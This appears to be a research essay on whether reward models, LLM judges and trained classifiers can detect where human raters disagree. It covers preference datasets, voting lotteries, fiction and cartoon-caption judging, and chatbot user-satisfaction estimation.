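Suppose half of all readers strongly prefer response A and the other half strongly prefer B. A Bradley–Terry model trained on all their votes should give the two responses equal scores. But it should also do so if A and B are nearly identical and readers pick at random. Equal scores could therefore mean that readers disagree strongly or that they have no preference.

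Reward models often give two responses different scores even when raters dispute which is better. Zhang and colleagues, who published the individual ratings behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's merged ratings. The average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most of them called a tie. When each response was significantly preferred by at least one rater, the gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for an agreed winner.

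Small gaps did not help identify these contested pairs. Across several reward models from 2024, the AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.49, where 0.5 is guessing. Training on every vote instead of the majority label made little difference. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, scored lowest. Its gaps tended to be larger on contested pairs, so flagging its largest gaps would have scored 0.60. One plausible reason is that the two responses in a contested pair often differ sharply, for example in length or in whether they refuse, and reward models learn firm general preferences about these differences.

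An LLM judge that can declare a tie might seem more promising. The table shows how often one named a winner.

| Type of pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most raters called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Raters diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Raters significantly preferred each response | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge named a winner about as often on the most contested pairs as on those where raters agreed, so its choice of a winner is no evidence that readers agree. Naming a winner on a contested pair isn't necessarily a mistake, since a judge asked for the better response may reasonably name the one that 60% of people prefer.

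### Predicting the spread as well as the average

Zhang and colleagues also trained two distributional reward models, which predict how ratings are spread. One gives each response an average score, μ, and a standard deviation, σ. It treats the scores that different readers would give as a bell curve, so the difference between two responses is also a bell curve:

r_A − r_B ~ Normal(μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

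The first term is the average difference and the second is its variance. The formula includes the correlation, ρ, because a reader who likes A will probably also like a similar B. During training, the researchers estimated ρ from the share of raters who called the pair a tie.

A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. The area under the curve in each range is the predicted share of raters who give that answer. Training brings these predictions closer to the actual shares.

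Suppose two responses have equal averages and ρ is zero. If σ is 0.4 for both, the model predicts that 62% of raters will call a tie and fewer than 1% will significantly prefer either response. If σ is 1.4 for both, it predicts that 20% will call a tie and 22% will significantly prefer each response. A standard reward model would show a gap of zero in both cases.

To rank pairs by how contested they are, the researchers calculated

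|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B)

where λ is a weight chosen on separate data. A lower result means a more contested pair. With λ set to 1, the two examples score −0.8 and −2.8.

The other model is a classifier that predicts what share of raters would give a response each score from 1 to 5. Its measure of dispute is the predicted share of 1s multiplied by the predicted share of 5s. This would be 0.25, the highest possible value, for the relatives who split evenly between 1 and 5 over the joking condolence message, and 0 for the lukewarm colleagues. It would also be 0 for an audience split evenly between 2 and 4, so the measure misses milder disputes. But it can be calculated for a single draft, unlike a gap between two scores.

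| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, merged labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Older mean-and-variance model | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| New mean-and-variance model | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Rating classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Accuracy here is how often the model gave the higher score to the response a rater preferred. The new mean-and-variance model matched the standard one on accuracy and was better at finding contested pairs. The older version, from *Distributional Preference Learning*, did worse, possibly because it treats the two scores as independent and ignores ties and the strength of preferences. The classifier needs separate ratings for each response, so the researchers could train it only on HelpSteer2.

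Each test used 500 pairs, of which about 75 would be contested in HelpSteer2, so the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04. The classifier is clearly better than guessing, but its lead over the mean-and-variance model could be due to chance. Each pair's label also comes from only three to five raters, so even a perfect detector would score well below 1.

### How many flags would be right?

At an AUROC of 0.648, many of a detector's flags are wrong. The table illustrates this with 1,000 pairs, of which 150 are contested, the same proportion as in HelpSteer2. The calculation assumes that the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width for contested and uncontested pairs.

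| False-alarm rate | Contested pairs caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 of 150 | 43 of 850 | 32% |
| 20% | 57 of 150 | 170 of 850 | 25% |
| 62% | 120 of 150 | 527 of 850 | 19% |

At a 20% false-alarm rate, the detector catches 38% of contested pairs. An editor who read all 227 flagged pairs would find 57 contested ones (25%), compared with about 34 in a random sample of the same size. This helps an editor who planned to check a sample anyway, but it isn't good enough for catching most disputes, because catching 80% of them means reading nearly two-thirds of all pairs.

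When failures are rare, a system's false alarms can far outnumber its correct flags. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes 21 automated evaluators that check the output of MagicSchool's AI tools for schools, which millions of teachers use. The evaluators look for failures such as unsafe replies to students, and at first only 0.6% of their flags were correct. The team then required several runs of a judge to agree that an output had failed, chose a suitable judge model for each evaluator, and softened the grading instructions. These changes raised the share of correct flags to 49%, and the system still caught every case in an artificial set of egregious failures.

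These flags mark failures, and the method may not work for flagging disputes. Several runs of a judge can easily agree on an egregious failure. Disputed outputs are usually less obvious, so requiring the runs to agree could remove many correct flags along with the false ones.

### Can disagreement among models serve as a flag?

A team without individual ratings to train on could ask several models to judge an output and flag it when the models disagree. Nakamura and colleagues provide the most direct support, since their 13 models disagreed most about the political texts that divided three trained people. The 165 crowd workers in the study were also more divided over these texts. Clarifying a vague set of coding instructions increased agreement among the people and between people and models, so the instructions caused part of the shared disagreement. Finding such disagreement is useful, but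 it differs from a dispute about taste, which clearer instructions would not settle.

In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two LLM judges and two people marked answers to riddles from different cultures. The people disagreed about whether an answer was right 27% of the time when the judges disagreed, but only about 3% of the time when the judges agreed. If the judges disagreed on, for example, a tenth of the answers, flagging those answers would catch nearly half of the human disagreements.

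However, the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. Both accepted 9% of the answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected. Each judge also rejected more than a quarter of the valid answers that differed from the expected one. When two judges make the same mistake, they agree, so the answer isn't flagged.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, found the same weakness in judgments with no clear right answer. Five models and three people scored each of 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between the scores of two models, two people, or a model and a person.

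| Quality | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

The judges came fairly close to people on task quality, which meant meeting requirements that could be checked. On the other two qualities, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but they agreed with people much less. The gap was larger still for answers to health questions. When judges chose the better of two answers, kappa was 0.445 between judges and 0.128 between judges and people. The researchers' examples of where judges and people diverge include the affordability of care, unnecessary medical treatment and the emotional framing of an answer.

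Adding more judges helped only up to a point. For linguistic acceptability, a single judge's scores correlated at about 0.25 with the average of two people's scores, and the average of five judges correlated at about 0.38. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would reach only about 0.40, just below the 0.43 for one more person. (These correlations are converted from the angles that the paper reports.)

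This study tested whether models score like people, not whether models disagree with each other about the same outputs that people do, so it doesn't contradict the findings on political texts. Together, the two results suggest that disagreement among models is a good reason to look at an output, but that agreement among them is weak evidence that people will agree, especially about something the models all overlook.

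Disagreement between audiences can be even harder to detect. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) found that one judge's ratings of news summaries had a correlation of 0.55 with experts' ratings and 0.04 with crowd workers' ratings. A panel of three experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did, and the gap remained with a judge 64 times larger. The experts' ratings depended on which system had written the summary, while the crowd's depended mainly on the article. Careless work by the crowd may explain some of this difference. But if several models all rate summaries as experts do, they will agree on the ones that experts like and ordinary readers don't, so disagreement among the models won't flag them.

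### Can a model's own doubts reveal a dispute?

Using a single model's uncertainty would take less computation. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) provides some evidence that this could work. Models answered questions about the reasoning in court opinions and dissents, and they chose the option "hard to say" more often when three human annotators had disagreed.

The link is weak in most other studies, including Inoshita and colleagues' study of emotion labels. Changing GPT-5.4-mini's temperature had almost no effect on the link. A much smaller model trained on the same collection of Reddit comments reached a correlation of 0.47, compared with at most 0.24 for the prompted models, although it may have seen some of the test comments during training. Prompted models were best at recognising emotions expressed in plain words, such as gratitude and love, and poor at recognising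 those that depend on context, such as approval. They could also struggle with sarcasm and tactful advice, which depend on context too.

More reasoning doesn't reliably help models predict disagreement. Ni and colleagues found that models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers were worse at it, although asking ordinary chat models to think step by step made them better. Training that rewards a single correct answer may teach a model to choose one answer even when people disagree, but the study didn't establish the cause.

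The most thorough recent test is *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026). They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect labelled every comment in that dialect as sexist or not. A comment counted as contested if the three disagreed, which happened for 31% of the test comments. They compared GPT-5.6 Terra with small Arabic models trained on these labels, and with a simple baseline that considers which words a comment contains but not their order.

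| Method | AUROC for contested comments |
|---|---|
| Trained Arabic models | 0.580–0.672 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted with examples | 0.536–0.620 |
| Word-based baseline | 0.586–0.600 |

GPT-5.6 Terra predicted the majority label best, but it was mostly no better than the baseline at finding disputes. It tended to label religious advice about modesty as sexist when the annotators didn't. The trained models did slightly better when they learned from the share of annotators who had called a comment sexist rather than from the majority label. This also made their predictions less extreme in general, which brought them closer to the annotators on contested comments and further away on unanimous ones.

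Bazaid and Zubiaga conclude that none of the models reliably identifies contested comments. Their conclusion is fair, but having so few annotators per comment also limits the score a model can reach. If half of all comments split people evenly and 90% of people agree on the rest, a perfect detector would score 0.74 with three annotators per comment. On that assumption, 0.672 is closer to the limit than it looks, although a detector with that score would still produce many false alarms.

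Other researchers correct a judge's predictions using individual ratings. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) retrains the judge to match the spread of people's ratings. It also varies the target distributions slightly during training so that the judge doesn't rely too heavily on a few noisy ratings. Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, leave the judge's weights unchanged and learn small adjustments to its internal activity. They compared several approaches on 14 sets of ratings, including HelpSteer2, using a measure of distance between distributions that runs from 0 to 0.83.

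| Approach | Average distance from people's ratings |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | 0.565 |
| Best method that adjusts only the judge's output | 0.377 |
| Adjusting internal activity | 0.352 |
| Retraining the judge | 0.338 |

Most of the improvement came from adjusting the output. NAPHA, a similar method that Steindl and colleagues proposed in 2026, accounts for how uncertain the judge is, and its better version reached 0.396. These results suggest that much of the original error was general overconfidence, which a correction can fix without learning which outputs are contested. Lyu and colleagues didn't test their method as a flag, but they found it useful for estimating averages. When people had rated 10% of the outputs, adding the corrected predictions helped as much as collecting 38% to 39% more human ratings on HelpSteer2 and a related set of coding answers.

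### What should happen after a flag?

Many flags will be wrong, so the best response to a flag depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. Human review is the most flexible option, and it may also catch other kinds of errors, because models make more mistakes on contested material. In the Arabic study, GPT-5.6 Terra and the standard trained models got the majority label wrong on 30% to 45% of contested comments, compared with 9% to 23% of unanimous ones. Reviewers can also use flagged cases to improve the rules. Nakamura and colleagues recommend having people read the texts that models disagree on and then clarifying the coding instructions.

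Editors would review flagged outputs more quickly if each flag came with a reason. Cao and colleagues selected pairs of outputs on which their 21 LLM judges had split. On these pairs, two judges chose the same winner only 49.8% of the time but agreed on 84.3% of the separate qualities. A system could report that one draft is shorter and the other more vivid, and let the editor decide which matters more to the audience. Its reports on whether the final answer was correct would be less reliable, because judges who chose different winners agreed about that only 66% of the time.

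If the request was vague, a chatbot can ask a clarifying question. Before writing the condolence note, it could ask whether the colleague is religious. But if only a quarter of its flags are right, three out of four questions will be about something that wouldn't have caused a dispute. Offering a religious and a secular version takes less effort from the user, because they can ignore the one they don't need.

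Current evaluation methods may discourage clarifying questions. Zhang and colleagues used an LLM judge to score responses to underspecified requests. Responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for those that asked for clarification. The researchers didn't report whether users shared this preference. Either way, a developer who trained a chatbot to maximize these scores would teach it to ask fewer questions.

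The judge also favoured compliance over refusal, choosing the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time in contested pairs where only one response complied with the request. When both responses refused, it favoured those that suggested a solution or professional help over those that only said they could not comply. A chatbot that consistently refuses certain requests would therefore score lower, even on requests where people disagree about whether refusing is right.

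One solution is to remove contested requests from the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues tried this on WildBench, which uses an LLM judge to compare models on requests from real users. They scored each request by running their rating classifier on the five top-ranked models' answers and averaging the results. They read the 50 requests with the highest scores, about 5% of the total. In 21 of them, some models had complied and others had refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying response every time. Another eight were underspecified. In six of these, a model had asked for clarification, and the judge preferred the other response in five.

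At least 29 of the 50 flags pointed to a recognisable source of dispute. But the researchers didn't read a random sample of 50 for comparison, and no new raters checked whether people disagreed about the answers. We therefore can't tell how much the classifier improved on chance.

Even a weak detector could be worth using to remove contested requests from a benchmark, because removing a request by mistake does little harm when a thousand are available. But a benchmark without contested requests can't test how well a model handles them. It might be better to move them to a separate test and score each answer by how many people in each group it satisfies.

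### When one choice has to serve everyone

Sometimes offering several versions isn't possible. Suppose 200 people will attend a memorial, and the organiser must choose one text to read aloud. The table shows invented satisfaction rates.

| Text | 80 relatives | 70 colleagues | 50 friends | Everyone | Least satisfied group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prayer | 90% | 60% | 20% | 62% | 20% |
| Tribute | 45% | 70% | 50% | 55% | 45% |
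| Poem | 60% | 40% | 80% | 58% | 40% |

The prayer is best if the organiser wants to satisfy as many people as possible, although it satisfies only a fifth of the friends. The tribute is best if the organiser wants to do as well as possible for the least satisfied group, even though it satisfies the fewest people overall.

A vote doesn't settle the question. Suppose everyone ranks the texts by their group's rates. The prayer then beats the poem by 150 votes to 50, the poem beats the tribute by 130 to 70, and the tribute beats the prayer by 120 to 80. Whichever text the organiser picks, a majority would prefer a different one.

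Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, discuss a method from voting theory for such cases. It picks an option at random, using probabilities that no alternative can beat on average. Let M_ij be the share of people who prefer option i to option j, minus the share who prefer j to i. The maximal lottery chooses the probabilities p_i that make the smallest of these sums, one for each rival j, as large as possible:

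p₁M₁j + p₂M₂j + p₃M₃j + …

For the memorial, M is 0.5 for the prayer against the poem, 0.3 for the poem against the tribute, and 0.2 for the tribute against the prayer. The lottery gives the prayer a 30% chance, the tribute 50% and the poem 20%. Against the prayer, the sum is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0, and it is also 0 against the tribute and the poem. If one option beat each of the others in a vote, the lottery would always choose it.

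Averaged over many draws, the lottery would satisfy about 62% of relatives, 61% of colleagues and 47% of friends, all higher than the tribute's guaranteed 45%. But the audience hears only one text, and in three draws out of ten it would be the prayer that most of the friends dislike. The lottery also uses only people's rankings, not how strongly they feel.

Small changes in the audience can change the result abruptly. In an example from Khalaf and colleagues, most English speakers prefer Model 1 to Models 2 and 3, and Model 2 to Model 3. Most Spanish speakers prefer Model 1 to Model 2, Model 2 to Model 3, and Model 3 to Model 1. All these majorities are the same size. If 49% of users speak English and the rest speak Spanish, the maximal lottery selects Models 1 and 3 with a probability of about 49.5% each. If 51% speak English, it always selects Model 1, although most Spanish speakers prefer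 Model 3 to it.

Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose robust lotteries, which maximise the lowest win rate that any group could have against any rival. For the memorial, a robust lottery would give each text an equal chance. Under the ordinary lottery, friends would prefer the selected text to a poem only 10% of the time, counting a tie as half. The robust lottery raises this to 17%, and relatives and colleagues get the same minimum win rate against their own favourites.

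The team also applied both methods to votes from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and grouped the votes by the language of the request. The ordinary lottery always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of these 2025 models on average. The robust lottery split its choices among four models from different companies and had a clearly higher win rate in the group it served worst.

All of these rules need fairly accurate estimates for each group. If the organiser overestimated the relatives' satisfaction with the prayer by 10 points, the prayer's true overall rate would be 58%, no better than the poem's. Lotteries make more sense for a service that answers thousands of anonymous requests than for a single memorial. A service that can identify each reader doesn't need a lottery, because it can send the prayer to the relatives and the poem to the friends.

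## Can models predict how readers will receive creative work?

Few collections of creative text have enough ratings per item to test predictions of how readers will react. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) introduces one that does, Infinity-Chat, a set of 26,070 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. About 58% of the requests ask for creative content, such as a poem or a joke.

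For their rating study, Jiang and colleagues used 50 requests, each with 15 answers from a range of models. Twenty-five people scored each answer for overall quality from 1 to 5, giving 18,750 scores. They also made ten pairs of answers per request and had 25 people compare each pair, giving another 12,500 judgments. The 2,296 raters came from Prolific. All had English as their first language, and about 85% were American, British or Canadian.

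The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. If p_k is the share of raters who chose option k, then

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p₅ log₂ p₅)

Entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same score and 2.32 when scores are spread evenly over all five points. Many answers had high entropy, and on some pairs people split almost evenly among the five options, from "much better" to "much worse".

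However, entropy does not depend on how far apart the scores are. The relatives' scores for the joking condolence message, split evenly between 1 and 5, have an entropy of 1, and so do the neighbours' scores, split evenly between 3 and 4. The colleagues' scores still have an entropy of 0.92, although eight of them gave a 3. High entropy may therefore mean that people feel differently about an answer, or that they all find it middling and score it a little differently.

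### Do models do worse on contested answers?

Jiang and colleagues compared the average human score for each answer with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four LLM judges. Each language model's score was based on how predictable the answer's wording was to that model. The researchers report that all three kinds of score tracked human averages less well when people disagreed about an answer, or when the answers were similar in quality.

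The result for similar answers is mostly what we would expect from choosing similar answers. Height predicts weight fairly well among adults in general and much less well among adults who all weigh about the same. If r is the correlation in the full set, and u is the spread of human averages in the selected set divided by their spread in the full set, the correlation should fall to

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

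even if the models are just as good at judging the selected answers. If the averages follow a bell curve, keeping the most similar 60% gives a u of 0.46. The table compares the correlations that this formula predicts with those that Jiang and colleagues found.

| Source of scores | All answers | Most similar 60% overall | Predicted by the formula | Most similar 60% for each request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
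| Language models | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Reward models | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| LLM judges | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The narrower range is enough to explain nearly all of the drop. When the researchers instead chose the most similar answers to each request, which preserves the differences between requests, the correlation rose for language models, fell only slightly for reward models, and fell a little more for the judges. These correlations still reflect both the ability to tell which requests received good answers and the ability to tell which answer to a request is better. A separate correlation for each request would isolate the second ability.

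Selecting contested answers narrows the range of average ratings too. An answer with an average of 3 can have an entropy of up to 2.32, but one with an average of 4.5 can't exceed about 1.4, so the highest-entropy answers tend to have averages near the middle of the scale. Contested pairs also tend to have middle averages, because a pair that divides 25 people evenly has an average preference of about zero.

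The results for contested answers also depend on the measure of disagreement. Among the 30 answers with the highest entropy, the average correlation was −0.07 for reward models and 0.07 for judges. When Jiang and colleagues instead picked the 30 answers with the largest share of raters outside the most common score, the average correlation for reward models was 0.38, higher than in the full set. When they picked answers using a version of kappa, the average for judges was 0.32, about the same as in the full set. A correlation based on 30 answers has a standard error of nearly 0.2, so these differences could be due to chance.

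Even a clear drop would not show that models are bad at predicting disagreement, because nobody asked them to predict it. One of the researchers' concerns is that reward models exaggerate the differences between equally good answers. A correlation cannot show this, because doubling every gap between a model's scores would leave the correlation unchanged.

Researchers could use the ratings for a better test by asking a model what share of people would give each answer a 4 or 5, then comparing its forecasts with the real shares, which have a standard error of at most 10 percentage points. Testing forecasts for demographic groups would be harder. About 14% of the raters were Black, for example, so a typical answer has only three or four ratings from Black people.

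### Does the re-analysis affect the ratings?

*Artificial Hivemind* is better known for its claim that language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes the evidence for this claim. It does not re-analyse the human ratings, so its criticism does not directly affect the rating results.

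Jiang and colleagues' main example was a request for a metaphor about time. They described two clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label 2,150 of the original study's answers and found that 90% used a river and only about 3% used weaving. The rest were scattered over many rare comparisons, so the answers form one large cluster rather than two.

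The original study also counted two answers as alike if they scored above 0.8 on a measure of similarity in meaning. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas passed this threshold because both answers responded to the same request. The original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. Neither study compared the models with people, who may also give similar answers.

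Jiang and colleagues sorted the answers to each request into 15 clusters and took one from each. This reduced the number of near-identical answers, which would have revealed little about the raters' tastes. The raters probably saw more variety than someone who asks a chatbot the same thing several times, and they may have disagreed more as a result.

### Trained writers and general readers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that two kinds of reader want different things from AI prose. The researchers recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading US Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task with the same instructions and sample passages. The researchers also fine-tuned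 GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 of those authors.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. The table shows how often they chose the AI passage.

| AI passage | Question | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| From instructions and examples | Better writing | 27% | 57% |
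| From instructions and examples | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| From the fine-tuned model | Better writing | 58% | 70% |
| From the fine-tuned model | Closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

I converted the first two rows to percentages from the paper's odds ratios. The paper describes the trained writers' preference for human passages as six- to eight-fold, but these odds ratios are the square of how many times more often the writers chose the human passage. They chose it as better written nearly three times as often as the AI one, not eight times.

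Trained writers also agreed with each other more than general readers did. When they judged which of the unspecialised models' passages were better written, kappa was 0.41 among trained writers and 0.08 among general readers. Trained writers are therefore a useful audience group for these passages, but general readers agreed too little to be treated as one. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the low agreement to diverse tastes. That is plausible, but haste or indifference would also lower agreement, and the readers didn't judge the same pairs twice, so we can't check whether each reader was consistent.

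In a follow-up study, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) looked at the reasons people gave. Lay judges praised writing that flowed and was easy to follow. Experts wrote longer explanations and more often discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and particular images. They also penalised passages that explained too much. One lay judge complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for writing long sentences.

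Before fine-tuning, the follow-up's 28 expert judges preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs, and its 131 lay judges preferred it in 44.0%. After fine-tuning, experts preferred the AI passage in 62.2% of pairs and lay judges in 68.9%. The writers, passages and agreement figures all appear to be the same as in the first study, so the expert results are not an independent replication. They look more decisive than the first study's because the follow-up counts only the majority verdict of three experts on each pair, which leaves out dissenting votes.

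Neither study reports asking a model to predict either group's verdicts. The closest thing is an analysis using Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. In the comparison made before the model was fine-tuned, trained writers tended to reject passages with high Pangram scores, and general readers did not. But Pangram flagged 97% of those AI passages and none of the human ones, so the analysis mostly repeats the finding that trained writers preferred human work. Pangram flagged only 3% of the fine-tuned model's passages, so it would be little help in predicting where the groups will differ on those.

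A model would need to beat a simple rule that uses only the reader's group. For the unspecialised models' passages, the rule always forecasts a 27% chance that a trained writer will prefer the AI passage and a 57% chance that a general reader will. Its average Brier score is 0.221 (lower is better), compared with 0.244 for forecasting 42% for everyone. A useful model would also have to predict which passages each group would like.

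### Who finds it funny?

*The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption each week and invites readers to supply one. Visitors to a website rate the thousands of entries "unfunny", "somewhat funny" or "funny". According to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a collection of difficult tests for language models, each caption has between a few dozen and a few thousand ratings. An earlier benchmark, *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022), treated the magazine's editors and this crowd as separate audiences, but later work has mostly tried to predict the crowd's judgments.

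*Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether personas help models pick the cartoon caption a crowd preferred. Models read a description of a cartoon and chose between a caption from the crowd's top ten and one ranked around 1,000th. The nine personas included a lawyer, a literature student and Bob Mankoff, the former cartoon editor who created the caption contest. GPT-4o got 73.5% of 200 pairs right without a persona and between 71.5% and 76.5% with one. Every persona made o3-mini less accurate.

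The best persona's three-point gain is about one standard error, and it was the best of nine attempts. On a test about five times as large, GPT-4o with its best persona scored 67.3%. The study compared every persona with the same crowd. It included Mankoff's own choices for some captions but doesn't report whether the Mankoff persona agreed with him.

Training worked much better. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs of captions from 279 contests and tested it on 100 others.

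| Judge | Top 10 or about 1,000th | Ranks 30–39 or 300–309 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| Five humour experts, average | 78.0% | 61.6% |
| Mankoff, the best of the five | 85.3% | 68.0% |

Zhou and colleagues say the fine-tuned model matches human experts, but the experts picked the caption they found funnier, while the model had learned what the crowd preferred. The experts' 78% measures how often their own taste agreed with the crowd's, and they might have scored higher if asked to predict the crowd's choice. They also judged only 50 pairs of each kind, so their scores are less certain than the model's.

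Even the fine-tuned model was right less than two-thirds of the time on the closer pairs, although the captions in each pair were hundreds of ranks apart. An editor choosing between two promising jokes would have a harder task.

These results describe the average rating from one audience. With the original counts of each rating, researchers could test whether a model can tell captions that divide the crowd from captions that everybody finds somewhat funny. To test a model on different audiences, they would also need to know who cast the votes.

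### Judges and reward models for fiction

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) is a creative-writing benchmark built from Reddit stories and readers' votes on them. It has 43,827 pairs of stories for training and another 2,480 for testing. The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the story readers preferred in 73% of test pairs, while reward models trained on the training pairs reached 78%. With this many test pairs, the five-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the prompted models date from early 2025 and newer ones may have narrowed it.

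Researchers still use LitBench. *EnGRICH* (2026), which uses written human critiques to help train reward models, tests its models on each pair of LitBench stories in both orders and averages the results, so that a model cannot gain by favouring whichever story comes first.

LitBench tests models on new stories, but the votes come from the same kind of reader as the votes in the training data. Fein and colleagues also ran an online study with newly generated AI stories, and people's preferences supported the reward models' rankings. This study is better evidence than the benchmark that the models' judgments apply to other readers and to AI writing. It doesn't show that the models can predict how different groups of readers would judge a story.

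A score of 78% measures agreement with merged labels, so it is also not a satisfaction rate. Some benchmarks filter out pairs before testing. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) takes 263 pairs of creative texts from WritingPreferenceBench, where trained evaluators scored each text for creativity, style and emotional resonance. A pair qualified only if at least two of its three evaluators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. These rules exclude close calls, but a two-to-one split can still pass and is then counted as a settled preference.

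Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tested how much of readers' taste a written set of criteria can capture. Programs and an LLM judge scored texts on criteria such as "deliberate contrasts of image and tone", and one model received only these scores. A second model also received the full text and was trained directly on people's choices. On votes for Reddit stories, the first model had an AUROC (the chance of ranking a well-received story above a poorly received one) of 0.67, and the second had 0.79. The criteria therefore captured about 57% of the full model's advantage over guessing, compared with about 85% for Reddit jokes.

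Part of the full model's lead on stories may come from clues that have little to do with quality. When Spangher and colleagues corrected for such clues, the full model's AUROC fell towards 0.73, which would raise the criteria's share to about 72%. The full model was still ahead after the correction. When the two models chose different stories written for the same prompt, the full model picked the readers' favourite 1.5 times as often as the other did.

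The gap also depended on who chose the stories. For stories that editors or judges had selected for best-of lists, the criteria did as well as the full model. Giving an LLM judge a list of criteria may therefore be a reasonable way to predict editors' choices, while training on past votes helps more with predicting a crowd's votes. But the lists and the votes cover different stories, and across the study, expert selections were often the hardest to predict by any method, so there was less room for a gap.

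The vote totals also depend on how many people saw a story, so they are an imperfect record of how readers received it.

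## What does satisfaction measure in dialogue and advice?

A reader's vote is a deliberate judgment, but most chatbot users never cast one. Researchers estimate these users' satisfaction by asking for ratings, reading what they type next, or scoring the conversation against a rubric (a written list of criteria).

Ratings seem the most direct measure of satisfaction, but it matters who gives them. Raters in *LLM-Rubric* (2025) give an overall satisfaction score in response to a question that begins "Imagine you are the user who had this conversation". An outsider can spot a rude or confused reply but may not know what the user was hoping for. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), a model's satisfaction scores matched human reviewers' assessments in over 87% of cases. But the reviewers weren't the users, and they read the same transcripts as the model, so both could have misread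 the same people.

Follow-up messages at least come from the user. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these messages reveal about dissatisfaction, using 107 English conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked the responses that dissatisfied them. Models had to flag the user messages that came straight after a marked response, which made up 17.8% of the 824 user messages. The score was the share of flags that were correct, averaged over stricter and looser settings, so random flagging would score 17.8%.

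A small model trained on these data scored highest, at 33.2%, when given the user's last two messages. It scored 32.0% from the chatbot's response alone, so the user's own words added very little. GPT-5.1, prompted with two examples, scored 26.1% from the latest message. Messages from one conversation could appear in both the training and the test data, so the small model may have partly learned which conversations went badly.

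Some of the messages show why the task is hard. One dissatisfied user, who had asked for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop, replied only "SHORTER". Another user replied to programming advice with a line of code. GPT-5.1 classified the abrupt change as a sign of dissatisfaction, but the user had not reported any.

### Rubrics learned from rated dialogues

*Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPUR, a method in which a language model writes a rubric from conversations with known satisfaction labels, then scores new conversations against it. Each score comes with a breakdown that a developer can inspect.

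*Speaking the Right Language* (2025) uses SPUR to give each conversation a satisfaction score and a dissatisfaction score, then subtracts the second from the first to get a result between −100 and 100. A zero could mean that the user was very satisfied with one answer and very dissatisfied with another, or that the user showed no reaction. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025), which tests a later method, had to treat a range of SPUR scores as "neutral" because SPUR predicts only satisfaction or dissatisfaction.

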